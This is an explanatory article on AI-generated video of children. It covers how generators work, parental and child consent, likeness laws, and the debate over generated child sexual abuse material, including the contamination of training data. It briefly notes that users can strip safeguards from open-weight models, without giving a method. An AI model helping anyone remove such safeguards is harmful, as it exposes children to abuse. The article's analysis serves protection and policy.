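# AI-generated video of children: consent, misuse and safeguards

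## How generated video of children is made and what it can show

AI-generated video of children is footage in which software has created or altered the child. Some of it is made from a photograph of a real child, and some shows a child who has never existed. Families use it to animate old pictures, and advertisers can fill a scene with children without casting any. Other people use it to deceive, bully or abuse. According to *Artificial intelligence*, an explainer from the United Nations information centre UNRIC, at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries have disclosed that someone turned pictures of them into sexually explicit deepfakes.

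A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI so that it appears to show a real person or event. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, reserve the word for material that AI materially helped to make and that is realistic enough to give a credible false impression of who did what, when or where. Warming the colours of a school portrait falls well outside that definition, but making the child in it speak probably falls inside. Such footage uses a real child's likeness, which is the face, voice, body and way of moving by which other people recognise her.

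### From noise to a moving clip

Most current video generators are diffusion models. In training, software adds random noise to real clips in many small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to reverse each step. To make a new clip, the system starts with random noise and uses the network to remove a little at a time. An older method trained two networks against each other, one producing fake clips and the other trying to detect them. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes that method's decline to unstable training and to frames that did not match one another.

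A written description can steer the process. In a common technique that Wang and colleagues describe, the network estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the description and once without it. The system then exaggerates the difference by taking (1 + w) times the estimate with the description, minus w times the estimate without it, where w sets how closely the clip follows the description.

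The frames of a video must also be consistent with one another. Runway, which sells a video generator, explains in *how ai video generation works* that a diffusion model that doesn't account for time could produce a sharp tenth frame unrelated to the ninth. Developers therefore add a component that relates each frame to those around it, so that a face or a jumper stays the same from one frame to the next. This takes a great deal of computing, most of which many systems avoid by removing the noise from a compressed version of the clip, then expanding the result into full pictures.

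Image-to-video generation adds a still photograph to the instructions. Suppose a primary school wants a ten-second clip for its open day in which a pupil says "Welcome to our school", but has only her school portrait. The system keeps her face, her jumper and the grey backdrop from the portrait and has to invent the rest. If she posed with her mouth closed, the portrait doesn't show her teeth, and at seven she may be missing two of them. It also doesn't show her profile or include her voice. The model generates these missing details using patterns from footage of other people.

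One portrait has only fairly recently become enough to generate a video of someone. Older deepfake methods trained a model on one person and needed pictures of that person in many poses and lighting conditions. Gazis and colleagues describe how general-purpose models have largely removed this requirement, and *EditYourself* (2026), a research paper on altering footage of people speaking, treats a single source image as a normal starting point for a talking-head video. The change matters particularly for children, many of whom have hardly any presence online, because a class photograph on a school's website is now enough.

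### From 2022 to 2026

Generators that turn text into pictures reached a wide public in 2022. That October, the programmer Willison's *The AI that creates any picture you want, explained* directed readers to a video explainer that the news site Vox had made in June, before the best-known generators were widely available. Researchers applied the same method to video within the year. Two of the 2022 systems, Imagen-Video and Make-a-Video, could produce clips from text, but they needed what Wang and colleagues describe as a large amount of computation. Other researchers reduced the computation by generating video in a compressed space.

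OpenAI presented its video model Sora in February 2024 and later described it, in *Sora 2 is here* (2025), as "the first time video generation started to seem like it was working". On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2 with an app. The new model added synchronised dialogue and sound effects. Meanwhile, users had come to need less skill. In *Children and deepfakes*, a July 2025 summary for the European Parliament, Negreiro (2025) wrote that free mobile apps could do what had once required powerful tools.

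By November 2026, AI-generated video was expected to include sound, and clips commonly ran for 15 to 30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). These details are second-hand because the site was summarising another outlet's ranking, but the underlying scores come from people who judge clips without knowing which model made them. At least one of the top three models for quality had open weights, whereas closed models had dominated the field a year earlier, by the same account.

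### Closed and open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send requests to a service. The developer can refuse a request, inspect uploaded photographs, check the finished clip before delivering it, and close a user's account. It can also withdraw the product, as OpenAI did with Sora in April 2026.

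An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download, run on their own machine and alter. Requests don't pass through the developer, so the developer cannot refuse them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that a developer cannot recall such a model, because copies circulate indefinitely. A licence may forbid certain uses, but developers can do little to enforce it. Users can also remove the model's built-in safeguards on purpose, and they sometimes weaken them by accident when they adapt the model to a new task.

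Before animating the girl's face, a closed service could in principle ask the school whether her parents had agreed. If the school ran an open-weight model on its own computer, the question would come up only if a staff member raised it.

Open weights let independent researchers study the models and let small firms build on them without depending on a large one. Özcan and colleagues propose tying the degree of openness to evidence of safety rather than ending the practice, though how far that could work for video is a question of release policy. They also distinguish "open-weight" from "open source", because developers who publish weights often keep the training data private. Outsiders may therefore be able to download a video model but have no way to find out whether its developer trained it on pictures of children, or which children.

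The protection closed services offer depends partly on how good the open alternatives are. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimates that open-weight AI models in general are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The gap looks even smaller for video, if the ranking that gen-ai.news summarised is reliable.

### Four kinds of footage

Researchers who build detection software tend to sort deepfakes by technique. Gazis and colleagues list synthesising a whole face, swapping one face for another, transferring expressions, and altering attributes such as age. But consent and harm depend on whether there is a real child behind the footage and whether anyone could recognise that child. Sorted this way, generated footage of children falls into four kinds, and a school could make a welcome clip using any of them.

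The simplest kind of generated video animates a photograph of an identifiable child, meaning a real person under 18 whom viewers can recognise. For example, a school might animate a pupil's portrait and show the video at an open day, where parents recognise her. Her face comes from the photograph, but the smile and nod come from the model, as does the voice unless someone supplied a recording of her for it to imitate.

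A second possibility is to transfer a real child's face or movements to other footage. For example, the school might have film of an older pupil giving the welcome. An editor could replace his face with the girl's, or use the film to animate her portrait so that her face performs his expressions. *Stable Video-Driven Portraits* (2025), a technical paper, describes a system that does the latter with one still image and one video. Two real children now have a stake in the clip. The older boy is easy to overlook because his face is gone, but his friends might recognise him by the way he stands.

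A school that prefers not to use a real pupil might type a description, generate a portrait of a girl in uniform and animate it. The girl is a fictional child, meaning that she looks realistic but corresponds to no known person. She can still closely resemble a real person, whether or not the user intends it, because the model was trained on many real faces.

Finally, a teacher could read the line to a camera and use software to make herself look thirty years younger. The audience would see a seven-year-old, although the footage records a real performance by an adult who may have agreed to everything.

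These kinds of video can all look the same. They also overlap, for instance when an editor starts from a real pupil's portrait and changes it until nobody would recognise her. But legal wording often depends on the difference. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026) describes a new EU prohibition, applicable from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of "an identifiable natural person" without that person's consent. That phrase covers an identifiable child but does not obviously cover a fictional one, for whom protection would have to come from another rule.

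The term child sexual abuse material (CSAM) applies across the four kinds and means sexual depictions of a person under 18. The *Terminology Guidelines* (2025) from ECPAT, an international network against the sexual exploitation of children, recommend it in place of "child pornography", which can suggest that the child consented. Legal definitions differ by country, and many cover realistic generated material. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, also covers people who appear to be minors, including adults made to look like children. ECPAT advises against calling generated material "virtual" because it says the word plays down the harm.

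Nudification uses AI to make a clothed person in an ordinary picture appear naked. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) names it as one way people produce sexualised content involving children.

### What video adds to a photograph

A school portrait shows that a child once sat in front of a camera, but a clip made from it can make her appear to say something to a particular audience in a particular tone, and viewers will tend to hold her responsible for it. Even a harmless clip might show her recommending a school she may dislike. With a different script, she would accuse a classmate or advertise a toy. Gazis and colleagues describe the arrival of full video generation as a step from tampering with evidence to fabricating events, and a child is less able than most adults to deny a fabrication publicly.

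Video also conveys emotion differently from a portrait. A portrait holds one expression, usually posed, and everybody knows that. Over ten seconds of video, a face can hesitate, glance away or brighten, and people read feelings and character from such changes without thinking about it. When software animates a portrait, none of those reactions are the child's, and when it transfers a performance onto the child, they are the performer's.

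Voice and movement are even more personal. Systems that imitate a voice separate the speaker's timbre, rhythm and accent from the words, and can then apply them to any sentence. Movement is harder to copy from a photograph, because a photograph doesn't record it. A girl who stammers, or who holds one arm stiffly because of cerebral palsy, may speak fluently and move symmetrically in the generated video. Her family would see at once that something was wrong, but strangers would have no reason to doubt the clip. Some parents might find the correction more hurtful than a crude fake.

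Deepfakes are getting harder to detect, both by eye and with existing cybersecurity systems, according to UNRIC. Much of the audience for a clip of a child will be other children, and Negreiro notes that they have more trouble than adults identifying deepfakes.

Gazis and colleagues warn that as people get used to convincing fakes, it becomes easier to dismiss authentic footage as AI-generated. A pupil who films a real assault in a school corridor may then have to prove that it happened.

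## Whose consent is needed

The primary school preparing for its open day probably has a photo consent form on file. Many schools ask parents each year whether staff may photograph their child and put the pictures on the website, and the girl's parents ticked "yes". Whether the school may also animate her portrait on the basis of that form depends on what makes consent valid and who can give it for a seven-year-old.

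Valid consent is informed, free, specific and revocable. The person agreeing must understand what will happen and what could follow from it, be able to refuse without being penalized, agree to a particular use, and be able to withdraw consent later. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets much the same conditions and adds that consent must be unambiguous. Withdrawal is especially hard with generated video. A school can take a clip off its website the day a girl's mother objects, but it can't recover the copies that other families saved to their phones.

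### From the photograph to the video

The argument against relying on the form goes like this:

1. A young child cannot consent to a generated video of herself.
2. A parent may consent for her, but only in her interests.
3. Agreement to a photograph covers only the uses that the person agreeing could foresee.
4. A generated video shows the child doing things that never happened.
5. So agreement to a photograph does not cover generating a video from it.

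The claims about children and parents determine whose consent counts. The conclusion depends on the claims about foresight and invented acts, and on an unstated assumption that nobody who signed the form foresaw such acts.

Young children cannot consent to an AI-generated video of themselves, but many teenagers can. If a teacher asked a seven-year-old whether the school could make her picture talk, she might happily agree, and she would understand part of what she was agreeing to. But she would not understand that a stranger could copy the clip, and she could not guess how she will feel about it at fourteen. Negreiro points out that children's cognitive abilities are still developing, which is one reason deepfakes pose greater risks for them than for adults. Few seven-year-olds would feel free to turn a teacher down, either. These obstacles shrink with age. A fifteen-year-old who edits videos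 every evening may understand the technology better than her parents do. Since the Gillick case of 1985, English law has accepted that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if she understands enough about it, and it would be odd to demand more of her for a video.

Even a child too young to understand everything that might follow from a clip can dislike the idea of it and refuse. The girl loses nothing if the school films a willing teacher instead, so her refusal ought to be decisive.

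The most defensible rule is probably that a parent may agree to what is compatible with the child's interests, but may not trade those interests for somebody else's. This still rules out a good deal, particularly where the parent is being paid. Allowing parents to consent only to what benefits the child would be too strict, because it would forbid ordinary decisions such as moving house for a parent's career or taking a child to a long wedding. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, a 1989 treaty that every UN member except the United States has ratified, also sets a looser standard. It makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in official decisions and says they should be parents' "basic concern".

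Foresight is the weakest part of the argument. A parent who signed a form in 2015 could hardly have known that one class photograph would be enough to make a video of a child speaking, but a parent who signs in 2026 may well know. Parents can foresee a use without agreeing to it, just as people who go on holiday can foresee a burglary without agreeing to one. If consent depended on foresight, permission for photographs would expand as the technology became better known, until anyone who allowed a class picture had agreed to whatever software could do with it. Consent covers the purpose the form described and whatever a reasonable parent would regard as part of it. Cropping and brightening the portrait are part of putting it on a website, but writing a line for the girl and having her deliver it is a new purpose. If the argument relies on purpose instead of foresight, it applies to recent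 photographs as well as old ones.

The generated clip differs from a drawing or a retouched photograph because it presents a performance as the girl's when she gave none. Drawings and retouched photographs also show things that never happened, as when a photographer opens a blinking child's eyes on a computer. The girl may even have said "Welcome to our school" to some visitors last year, when nobody was filming, but she didn't give the performance in the clip. A label stating that AI made the clip would deal with the deception, but the school would still be using her face to deliver its message.

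Once its premises have been adjusted, the argument shows that the form doesn't cover the clip, but not that the clip is wrong or that nobody can permit it. The school has to ask the parents again, describing the video and preferably showing it to them before anyone else sees it, and it has to ask the girl as well. A consent declaration of the kind Sora used would record only that the person uploading her portrait claimed to have done this.

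### Parental authority and harmless clips

Parents already decide which pictures of their children become public. They enter babies in photo competitions and let football clubs post team pictures, usually without anyone raising the ethics of consent. It isn't obvious why a ten-second generated video should be treated differently.

One reply is that a parent who approves a photograph can see everything in it, while a parent who approves "digital content" doesn't know what the child will appear to do. This is a good reason to reject open-ended permission, but a weak one for overruling a mother who has watched the finished clip and likes it. Another reply is that parents' authority over public images is less complete than the objection assumes, and more like a trustee's than an owner's. Since February 2024, French law has required parents to protect a child's image rights jointly and to involve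 the child according to age and maturity. If the parents disagree, a family judge can forbid one of them to publish without the other's permission.

A harmless clip made for the family seems to wrong nobody, although an act can wrong a person without harming her. A father who secretly reads his daughter's diary wrongs her even if she never finds out, because he has intruded on something she kept private. A birthday clip made for the living room reveals nothing, and everyone watching knows where it came from. Parents do many things with small children without anyone's consent, and a private joke with a photograph can reasonably be one of them. This justification no longer holds when the clip leaves the family, because strangers don't know what is real and the child may have to live with what they believe.

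### A growing say, and a right to delete

The Convention gives children more say as they mature. Article 12 gives any child who can form her own views the right to express them in all matters affecting her, and requires adults to give those views weight according to her age and maturity. Article 5 ties parents' guidance to the child's "evolving capacities". Article 16 protects her privacy and reputation, with no exception for her own family. On one reasonable reading, a school should tell a seven-year-old about a planned clip and respect a refusal. By twelve, her agreement should be required as well as her parents'. By sixteen, her refusal should outweigh her parents' wish to go ahead, and her agreement alone might be enough for something trivial.

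Parents make many of the decisions before the child can express a view. In its General Comment No. 25 (2021), the UN committee that oversees the Convention lists parents' sharing of photographs online among the threats to children's privacy. *How Do We Protect Children in the Age of AI?* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, advises parents to think twice before posting and suggests covering a child's face with an emoji. It draws on the work of Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at the institute who studies how pupils use nudification apps against one another. She also recommends teaching children that respect for another person's body extends to images of it, including synthetic ones. Parents will find this awkward to teach if they post pictures of their own child over the child's objections.

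Parents who post a photograph on an open profile make it easy to take, but they have agreed only to let people look at it, not to let them animate it. The argument about the school's form applies to anyone who animates the photograph, if anything more strongly, since a stranger has no form at all.

Under the GDPR's right to erasure, people who later regret what adults shared about them can have an organisation delete their data in several situations, including when they withdraw the consent it relied on. The regulation's preamble specifically mentions people who agreed as children without fully understanding the risks, and they keep the right as adults. The right can cover generated footage as well as photographs. According to the notes to Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*, a first draft of Denmark's likeness bill in the parliament's records, an imitation of someone's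 voice or appearance can be personal data if it is possible in practice to identify the person from it.

The right to deletion has gaps where children most need it. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, so it doesn't cover a clip that stays in a family chat, though it generally covers a post open to the whole internet. Until a child is old enough to act for herself, the request would usually come from a parent, who may also have posted the picture. Freedom of expression can outweigh a request. Each request also reaches only the data holders who can be found, so a photograph in a dataset that researchers have already shared is especially hard to withdraw.

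### Where consent has no role

Sexual content is different because nobody's permission counts. A young child cannot understand what she would be agreeing to, and adults who abuse children exploit that. Her parents can consent only to uses compatible with her interests, and a sexual depiction of her never is.

An older teenager's understanding can affect whether a joke clip is acceptable, but it can't make a sexual one acceptable. Legal definitions of CSAM generally depend on the age of the person depicted, and many set that age at 18 even where the age of consent to sex is lower. If a sixteen-year-old tells her boyfriend that he may nudify her picture, the result is still unacceptable. She may be under pressure that nobody else can see, and she can't take the image back once he has it. She also couldn't license sexual footage of herself as a child after turning 18, because it would still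 depict a child. For the same reason, where a law forbids sexual deepfakes made without consent, as the new EU prohibition does, a child's supposed agreement shouldn't count as consent.

Stanford HAI reports that Pfefferkorn and her colleagues question whether criminal penalties are appropriate when the person who made the image is also a child. Their doubt is about how to treat that child, and is no reason to regard the image as permitted.

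### Likeness laws in late 2026

Traditional rules about photographs often protect someone other than the child. Under Danish copyright law, a photographer holds the rights in a picture but may not publish a commissioned portrait unless whoever commissioned it agrees. For a school portrait, that is likely to be the school or the parents. Likeness laws give the right to the person whose face or voice is imitated, which seems a better starting point but leaves open who exercises the right for a child.

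The United States has no uniform federal law of this kind, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes, and people rely on a patchwork of other protections. The leading proposal is the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), which would give every individual the right to authorise realistic digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), so it was not yet law at the start of October.

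Its rules for minors are unusually detailed. An adult could license a replica for up to ten years. A licence for someone under 18 could last only five years or until she turned 18, whichever came first. It would have to be in writing and describe the intended uses with reasonable precision, and a court would have to approve it. Under the version the committee approved, a living adult must sign personally, while a child's representative may sign for her. Court approval is the most valuable part because it involves someone who would not profit from the deal.

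Two provisions weaken this protection. The limits on length and the requirements for a written description and court approval do not apply if a union agreement that addresses digital replicas governs the licence. Material made under a licence can also stay in use on the same terms after the licence ends. A girl whose parents licensed her likeness when she was 12 could stop new footage at 18, but an old advertisement could keep running if the licence had allowed it. Of the four conditions for valid consent, the bill meets "specific" well but "revocable" poorly.

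The bill would also not cover a lot of footage of children. It applies to sharing with the public, so it would not prohibit making a clip and keeping it. It exempts satire, parody and news reporting, unless the replica is sexually explicit. It also excludes accredited nonprofit schools that are not seeking commercial advantage. If the school with the open day were publicly funded and in Ohio, it could probably animate the girl's portrait without liability under the bill. The version introduced in May would have let a parent or guardian sue on a child's behalf, with damages of at least $5,000 from an individual for each offending work. A label disclosing the use of AI would not have been a defence.

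In June 2025 Denmark's government and six other parties agreed on a general right against realistic digital imitations. The government's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* would forbid making such an imitation of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without "the consent of the person being imitated". The protection would also cover foreigners and last for 50 years after death. Satire and social criticism would stay lawful unless they amounted to misinformation that seriously endangered other people's rights or interests.

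The draft's main aim is to get material removed. It leaves the new right out of the Copyright Act's list of offences that carry a fine, and adds it to the section under which material can be taken down. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, explains that the right would give people a legal basis for using the procedures in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on content moderation. This suits a child who mainly wants a clip taken down. But the draft's clauses contain no rule about children. The person imitated must consent, and if that person is seven years old, the general law on parental authority determines who consents for her, with no time limit on the consent and no court review of the decision.

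The Danish timetable has slipped repeatedly. The first draft of the bill had a start date of 31 March 2026 and the later draft 1 July, but Denmark introduced the bill only in October, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Cyprus acted before Denmark, amending its copyright law in March 2026 to create a right against deepfake imitations of a person's physical characteristics, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

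Lawyers disagree about whether copyright law is the right way to protect a person's face. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) argues that Denmark is breaking with a European tradition in which voice and image are personality rights, which people cannot transfer and use mostly to defend themselves. *Copyright or personality rights?* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) examines the same choice. The American bill calls its right "a property right" and allows licensing, although nobody could sell the right outright during the person's lifetime. The choice matters more for children because an adult can decide for herself whether to license her face, while a child's face becomes an asset that someone else manages. A purely defensive right would give parents less to sell, and it would be enough for most children, who will never have a career in front of a camera.

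### Five hard cases

A father animates a photograph of his six-month-old daughter so that she waves, and sends the clip to her grandparents. The baby can't consent, but he can consent for her, and the clip is compatible with her interests. Neither the American bill nor the Danish one covers this kind of private sharing. He should still find out what the service does with the photograph. He should also label the file as AI-generated, because in ten years the family may remember it as the first time she waved, and she will have no memory of her own to correct them. If she finds it embarrassing at eleven and asks him to delete it, he should. Posting it publicly would be a separate decision and harder to justify.

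A thirteen-year-old makes a friend's profile picture sing in praise of an unpopular teacher, then posts the clip in the class group chat. The parents' consent is largely irrelevant here. The friend is old enough to agree to a mild joke, but he has to agree beforehand. If he is asked afterwards, in front of thirty laughing classmates, he may say "it's fine" only to avoid making things worse. The law is poorly suited to such cases. Danish criminal law already provides for a fine or up to six months in prison for sharing material that improperly manipulates someone's appearance, and the notes to the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* confirm that this can include a deepfake that puts words in a person's mouth. They add that parody and purely private use may be exempt. The American bill also exempts parody, as well as individuals who take a clip down as soon as they learn that it was unauthorised.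 That seems about right for a joke between friends, with the clip removed if the boy asks and the school stepping in if it isn't.

Generated footage could be kinder to children whose families earn money from a video channel, since a child would no longer have to repeat a surprised face six times or open a sponsor's toy when she would rather be outside. But it also removes the limit that a tired or sulking child places on what her parents can film. She could appear every day without anyone asking her, recommending products she has never touched. The parents who would consent for her also profit from the videos. An Illinois law in force since July 2024 makes such parents set aside part of the earnings for the child, but it does little for her control over her image. The lawsuit available under the May version of the U.S. Senate bill would help little either, since the parent who could sue for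 her would often be the one who had published the clip. That version also set a limit of three years from discovery, which could expire before she turned 18 unless a court paused it. Parental consent isn't enough in this case. Somebody independent should have to approve the arrangement, and the child should be able to stop it and to have the footage deleted when she grows up.

Film producers have good reasons for wanting a digital replica of a child actor. Children are allowed to work only short hours, they grow between the shoot and the reshoot, and a replica can perform stunts that would endanger a child. Consent can also come closest to being valid in this case, because a script describes the use and there are usually agents and lawyers to explain it. Under the American bill, a court could approve a licence for a 15-year-old boy that ended when he turned 18, after which any new footage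 would need his own signature. The finished film would stay in circulation, which is reasonable, since actors can't withdraw ordinary performances either. The exemption for union agreements is more worrying. A union may well negotiate better terms than a judge would insist on, but the bill doesn't require it to, and a 15-year-old has little influence over what the union accepts.

When a child has died, nobody can give fully valid consent. Relatives who animate her picture in private are doing something close to keeping her photograph on display, but a surviving sibling may find it unbearable and deserves a say. Public use is harder to justify, even by people who loved her. In August 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed an AI version of Joaquin Oliver, who was 17 when a gunman killed him at his school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. His parents had it made to campaign for gun control.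 They knew him and can claim to know what he would have wanted, but the words were still not his. Strangers who make a murdered child "tell her story" to an online audience can't claim to know what she would have wanted.

The law gives little guidance on who can consent for a child who has died. The GDPR doesn't cover the dead. Denmark's draft protects a likeness for 50 years after death, but it requires the consent of the person imitated and doesn't name anyone to give it once she has died. Under the American bill, the right passes to the heirs for ten years. They can extend it five years at a time, up to a maximum of 70 years, but only by showing that they have recently authorised public use of the likeness, for example by licensing it to an advertiser. Parents who kept their daughter's face out of public view would therefore lose the right after ten years.

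## When the child shown does not exist

The school wouldn't need any parent's permission if the pupil in its welcome clip were fictional. Nobody can wrong a child who doesn't exist, since she has no privacy to lose and can't grow up to be embarrassed by the footage. Those who think realistic footage of her still wrongs someone are concerned about real children: those whose pictures the model was trained on, those who happen to look like her, those whom a viewer might go on to abuse, and those waiting for help while an investigator searches for her.

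Campaigners and lawyers developed these objections mainly about sexual material, where the stakes are highest, so it makes sense to test them there before returning to the school.

### What the models learned from

A model that can produce a realistic child has almost certainly learned from pictures of real children, usually collected from the web without permission. Some models have also learned from data that included images of abuse. The evidence for this comes from LAION-5B, an index of links to about 5.8 billion captioned web images. The non-profit LAION compiled it for research, and companies trained several well-known image generators on parts of it.

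In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched the index for abuse images, mainly by hashing, which reduces an image to a short fingerprint that software can compare with those of known CSAM. The researchers therefore never had to look at the images, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. The search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties validated 1,008, 404 Media reported in *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*.

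LAION withdrew the dataset at once. The Stanford researchers called on anyone who had built a training set from it to delete that set or have it cleaned, according to Fortune (2023). LAION (2024) released a new version in August 2024, after comparing the index with more than 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from Stanford, and thinks most of the others had already stopped working.

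LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but the figure covers only material that those organisations already knew about. Fingerprint matching can't detect an abuse image that nobody has reported, and Thiel's study had found new suspected images as well as known ones. LAION also gave holders of old copies a safe way to remove the suspect entries, but could not make them use it. The removal did not change models that developers had already trained on the old version.

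The finding does not let anyone assume that a given generated image derives from a given child's abuse. The validated links made up about one in six million. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, that a model can combine things it learned separately, so it may be able to produce CSAM without having seen any. Cleaning the training data is therefore necessary but not enough. The campaign group PACT rightly says in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* that such images are "not created in a vacuum", but the wrong lies in the training. A survivor has a complaint against any developer who used the record of her abuse to build a product, even if the product never depicts a child.

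LAION-5B contains still pictures, so the good evidence for this objection concerns some image generators. For most video generators, outsiders can only guess.

### Resemblance and investigators' time

There are more than two billion children in the world, so an ordinary generated face will probably look like a real child's. We can only guess how often that child's classmates or neighbours will see the footage and believe it shows her. If they do, she suffers much the same harm as a child in a deliberate deepfake, and the law should treat her the same way. Resemblance is therefore a reason to doubt some claims that a child is fictional, but not a reason to object to footage in which nobody recognises anyone.

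The objection about investigators has better support. Police officers who find realistic footage of abuse don't know whether the child exists and must proceed as though she does. The main American clearing house for reports of CSAM says that even images that show no real child strain police resources and impede the identification of real victims. Two judges cited that statement in the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a federal appeal ruling on generated CSAM. They also noted a warning that offenders may disguise pictures of real abuse to look computer-generated. These accounts come from people close to the work and include no figures for the hours lost, but the mechanism they describe is hard to doubt.

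One objection to such video is that investigators may waste time searching for a child who does not exist. A hoax call to the fire brigade is similar, because it harms nobody in particular unless a house is burning somewhere else. The comparison suggests that the objection applies only to realistic material, since detectives don't search for a cartoon character. It also suggests that the objection is stronger against sharing the material than against keeping it, because a file that stays on a laptop takes up investigators' time only if they seize the laptop.

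### Does it encourage abuse or replace it?

UNICEF says that generated CSAM normalises the sexual exploitation of children and fuels demand, even when there is no identifiable victim. Its February 2026 statement gives survey figures for real children whose pictures were manipulated, but none for this claim. Some opponents of a ban predict the reverse, that people who would otherwise look for real abuse material or abuse a child may use generated images instead. Each prediction could be right about some people, but they can't both be right about the overall effect.

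The Seventh Circuit judges found the research inconclusive. In a 2021 study, the US Sentencing Commission reported that 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or alongside their offence, but this doesn't show that the images led to the conduct. In 2012 the commission wrote that, according to most research at the time, viewing CSAM does not cause people to commit sex offences if they have no other risk factors. A 2009 psychology paper that the judges cite offers three explanations for the link between fantasies and acts: the fantasies may encourage the acts, they may replay earlier ones, or something else, such as a strong sex drive, may produce both. All this work predates realistic generators, and figures for convicted people are a poor guide to people the police never caught.

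The claim that offenders use such material to groom children is better supported. The judges called it well known that abusers show obscene images to their victims, and Congress found in 1996 that the risk was the same whether the child in the image was real or generated. In the case before the judges, prosecutors allege that the defendant sent his images to a minor. But a state can punish that act directly, and it is unclear whether a ban on private possession would add much.

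The US Supreme Court's majority used a market version of the substitution argument in *Ashcroft, Attorney General, et al. v. Free Speech Coalition et al* (2002), the leading American ruling on sexual images of fictional children. They reasoned that few producers would "risk prosecution by abusing real children" if computer-made images were good enough.

This reasoning assumes that people abuse children to produce pictures for sale. Many abusers have other motives, and cheaper pictures would not stop them. Some buyers may also want real material because it is real, and generated images would not replace it for them. The concurring judges in the Seventh Circuit also raised the possibility that a market for generated CSAM could increase demand for real CSAM on which to train models.

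None of this refutes the argument that substitution works for individuals, which is plausible for at least some people. A proper trial would have to give participants CSAM and wait to see whom they harmed, so the question may stay open for a long time. More real children will be abused if lawmakers ban a substitute that works, or if they permit material that encourages abuse. However, the burden on investigators and the use of images in grooming count only in favour of restriction. Substitution would have to be common enough to outweigh these harms, and its supporters have not shown that it happens.

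### Ashcroft and the obscenity route

Before 2002, American law recognised two kinds of sexual material that the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, doesn't protect. One is obscenity. Under a 1973 test, a work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The other is CSAM made with real children, which states may ban even if it isn't obscene. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court explained that such material permanently records a child's abuse, so circulating it harms the child again, and that the trade in it gives people a reason to produce more.

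In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to any image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" engaging in sexually explicit conduct. An adult-entertainment trade association challenged the extension, and the US Supreme Court struck it down by six votes to three. The extension didn't fit the obscenity test, because it took no account of the whole work or its value. Someone who owned a serious film about teenagers, with adults in every role, could have faced severe punishment over a single scene. The reasoning in *Ferber* didn't apply either, because nobody had abused a child to make the image.

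The Court also rejected four practical arguments from the government. It rejected two of them on principles that better software would not change. A government may not ban speech fit for adults because children might see it, or suppress lawful speech to make unlawful speech easier to prosecute. The Court rejected the other two on factual judgements that new evidence could overturn. It judged that the link between such images and abuse was remote, and that generated images would, if anything, drive real ones off the market. Justice Thomas, who agreed with the result, thought that even the principle about prosecution might have to give way if technology ever made it impossible to prove that a child was real.

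The ruling did not protect altering innocent pictures of real children. A separate part of the 1996 law covered that, and the challengers did not contest it. The Court remarked that the altered pictures involve the interests of real children.

Civil-liberties groups welcomed the decision. The ACLU's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech* (2002) called it a "forceful defense of First Amendment principles". The same concern is behind the Center for Online Safety and Liberty's *COSL files an anti-thoughtcrime amicus brief* (2025), which opposes making it a crime to keep "obscene" fictional content at home. Their case is strongest for drawings, novels and films with a serious point about abuse or adolescence, since a broad ban could cover a survivor's own account of her childhood. It is much weaker for photorealistic CSAM with no purpose beyond arousal,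 although a court still needs a rule that separates the two.

In 2003, Congress banned obscene visual depictions of minors in sexually explicit conduct and specified that the minor need not exist. This gave obscenity law a new use. *The Myth Revisited* (Kinsley, 2026) examined prosecutions from 2015 to 2025 and found that traditional federal obscenity cases against producers of adult pornography had almost disappeared. Federal prosecutors now use the obscenity statutes mainly alongside CSAM charges.

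The 2003 law also covers drawings. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit upheld its use against a man convicted of receiving drawn images, because obscenity has no constitutional protection whether the children are real or fictional. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (March 2026), Hall and Carpenter asked the Supreme Court to take the case, stressing that the image was a hand-drawn cartoon of no real person.

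### The Anderegg rulings

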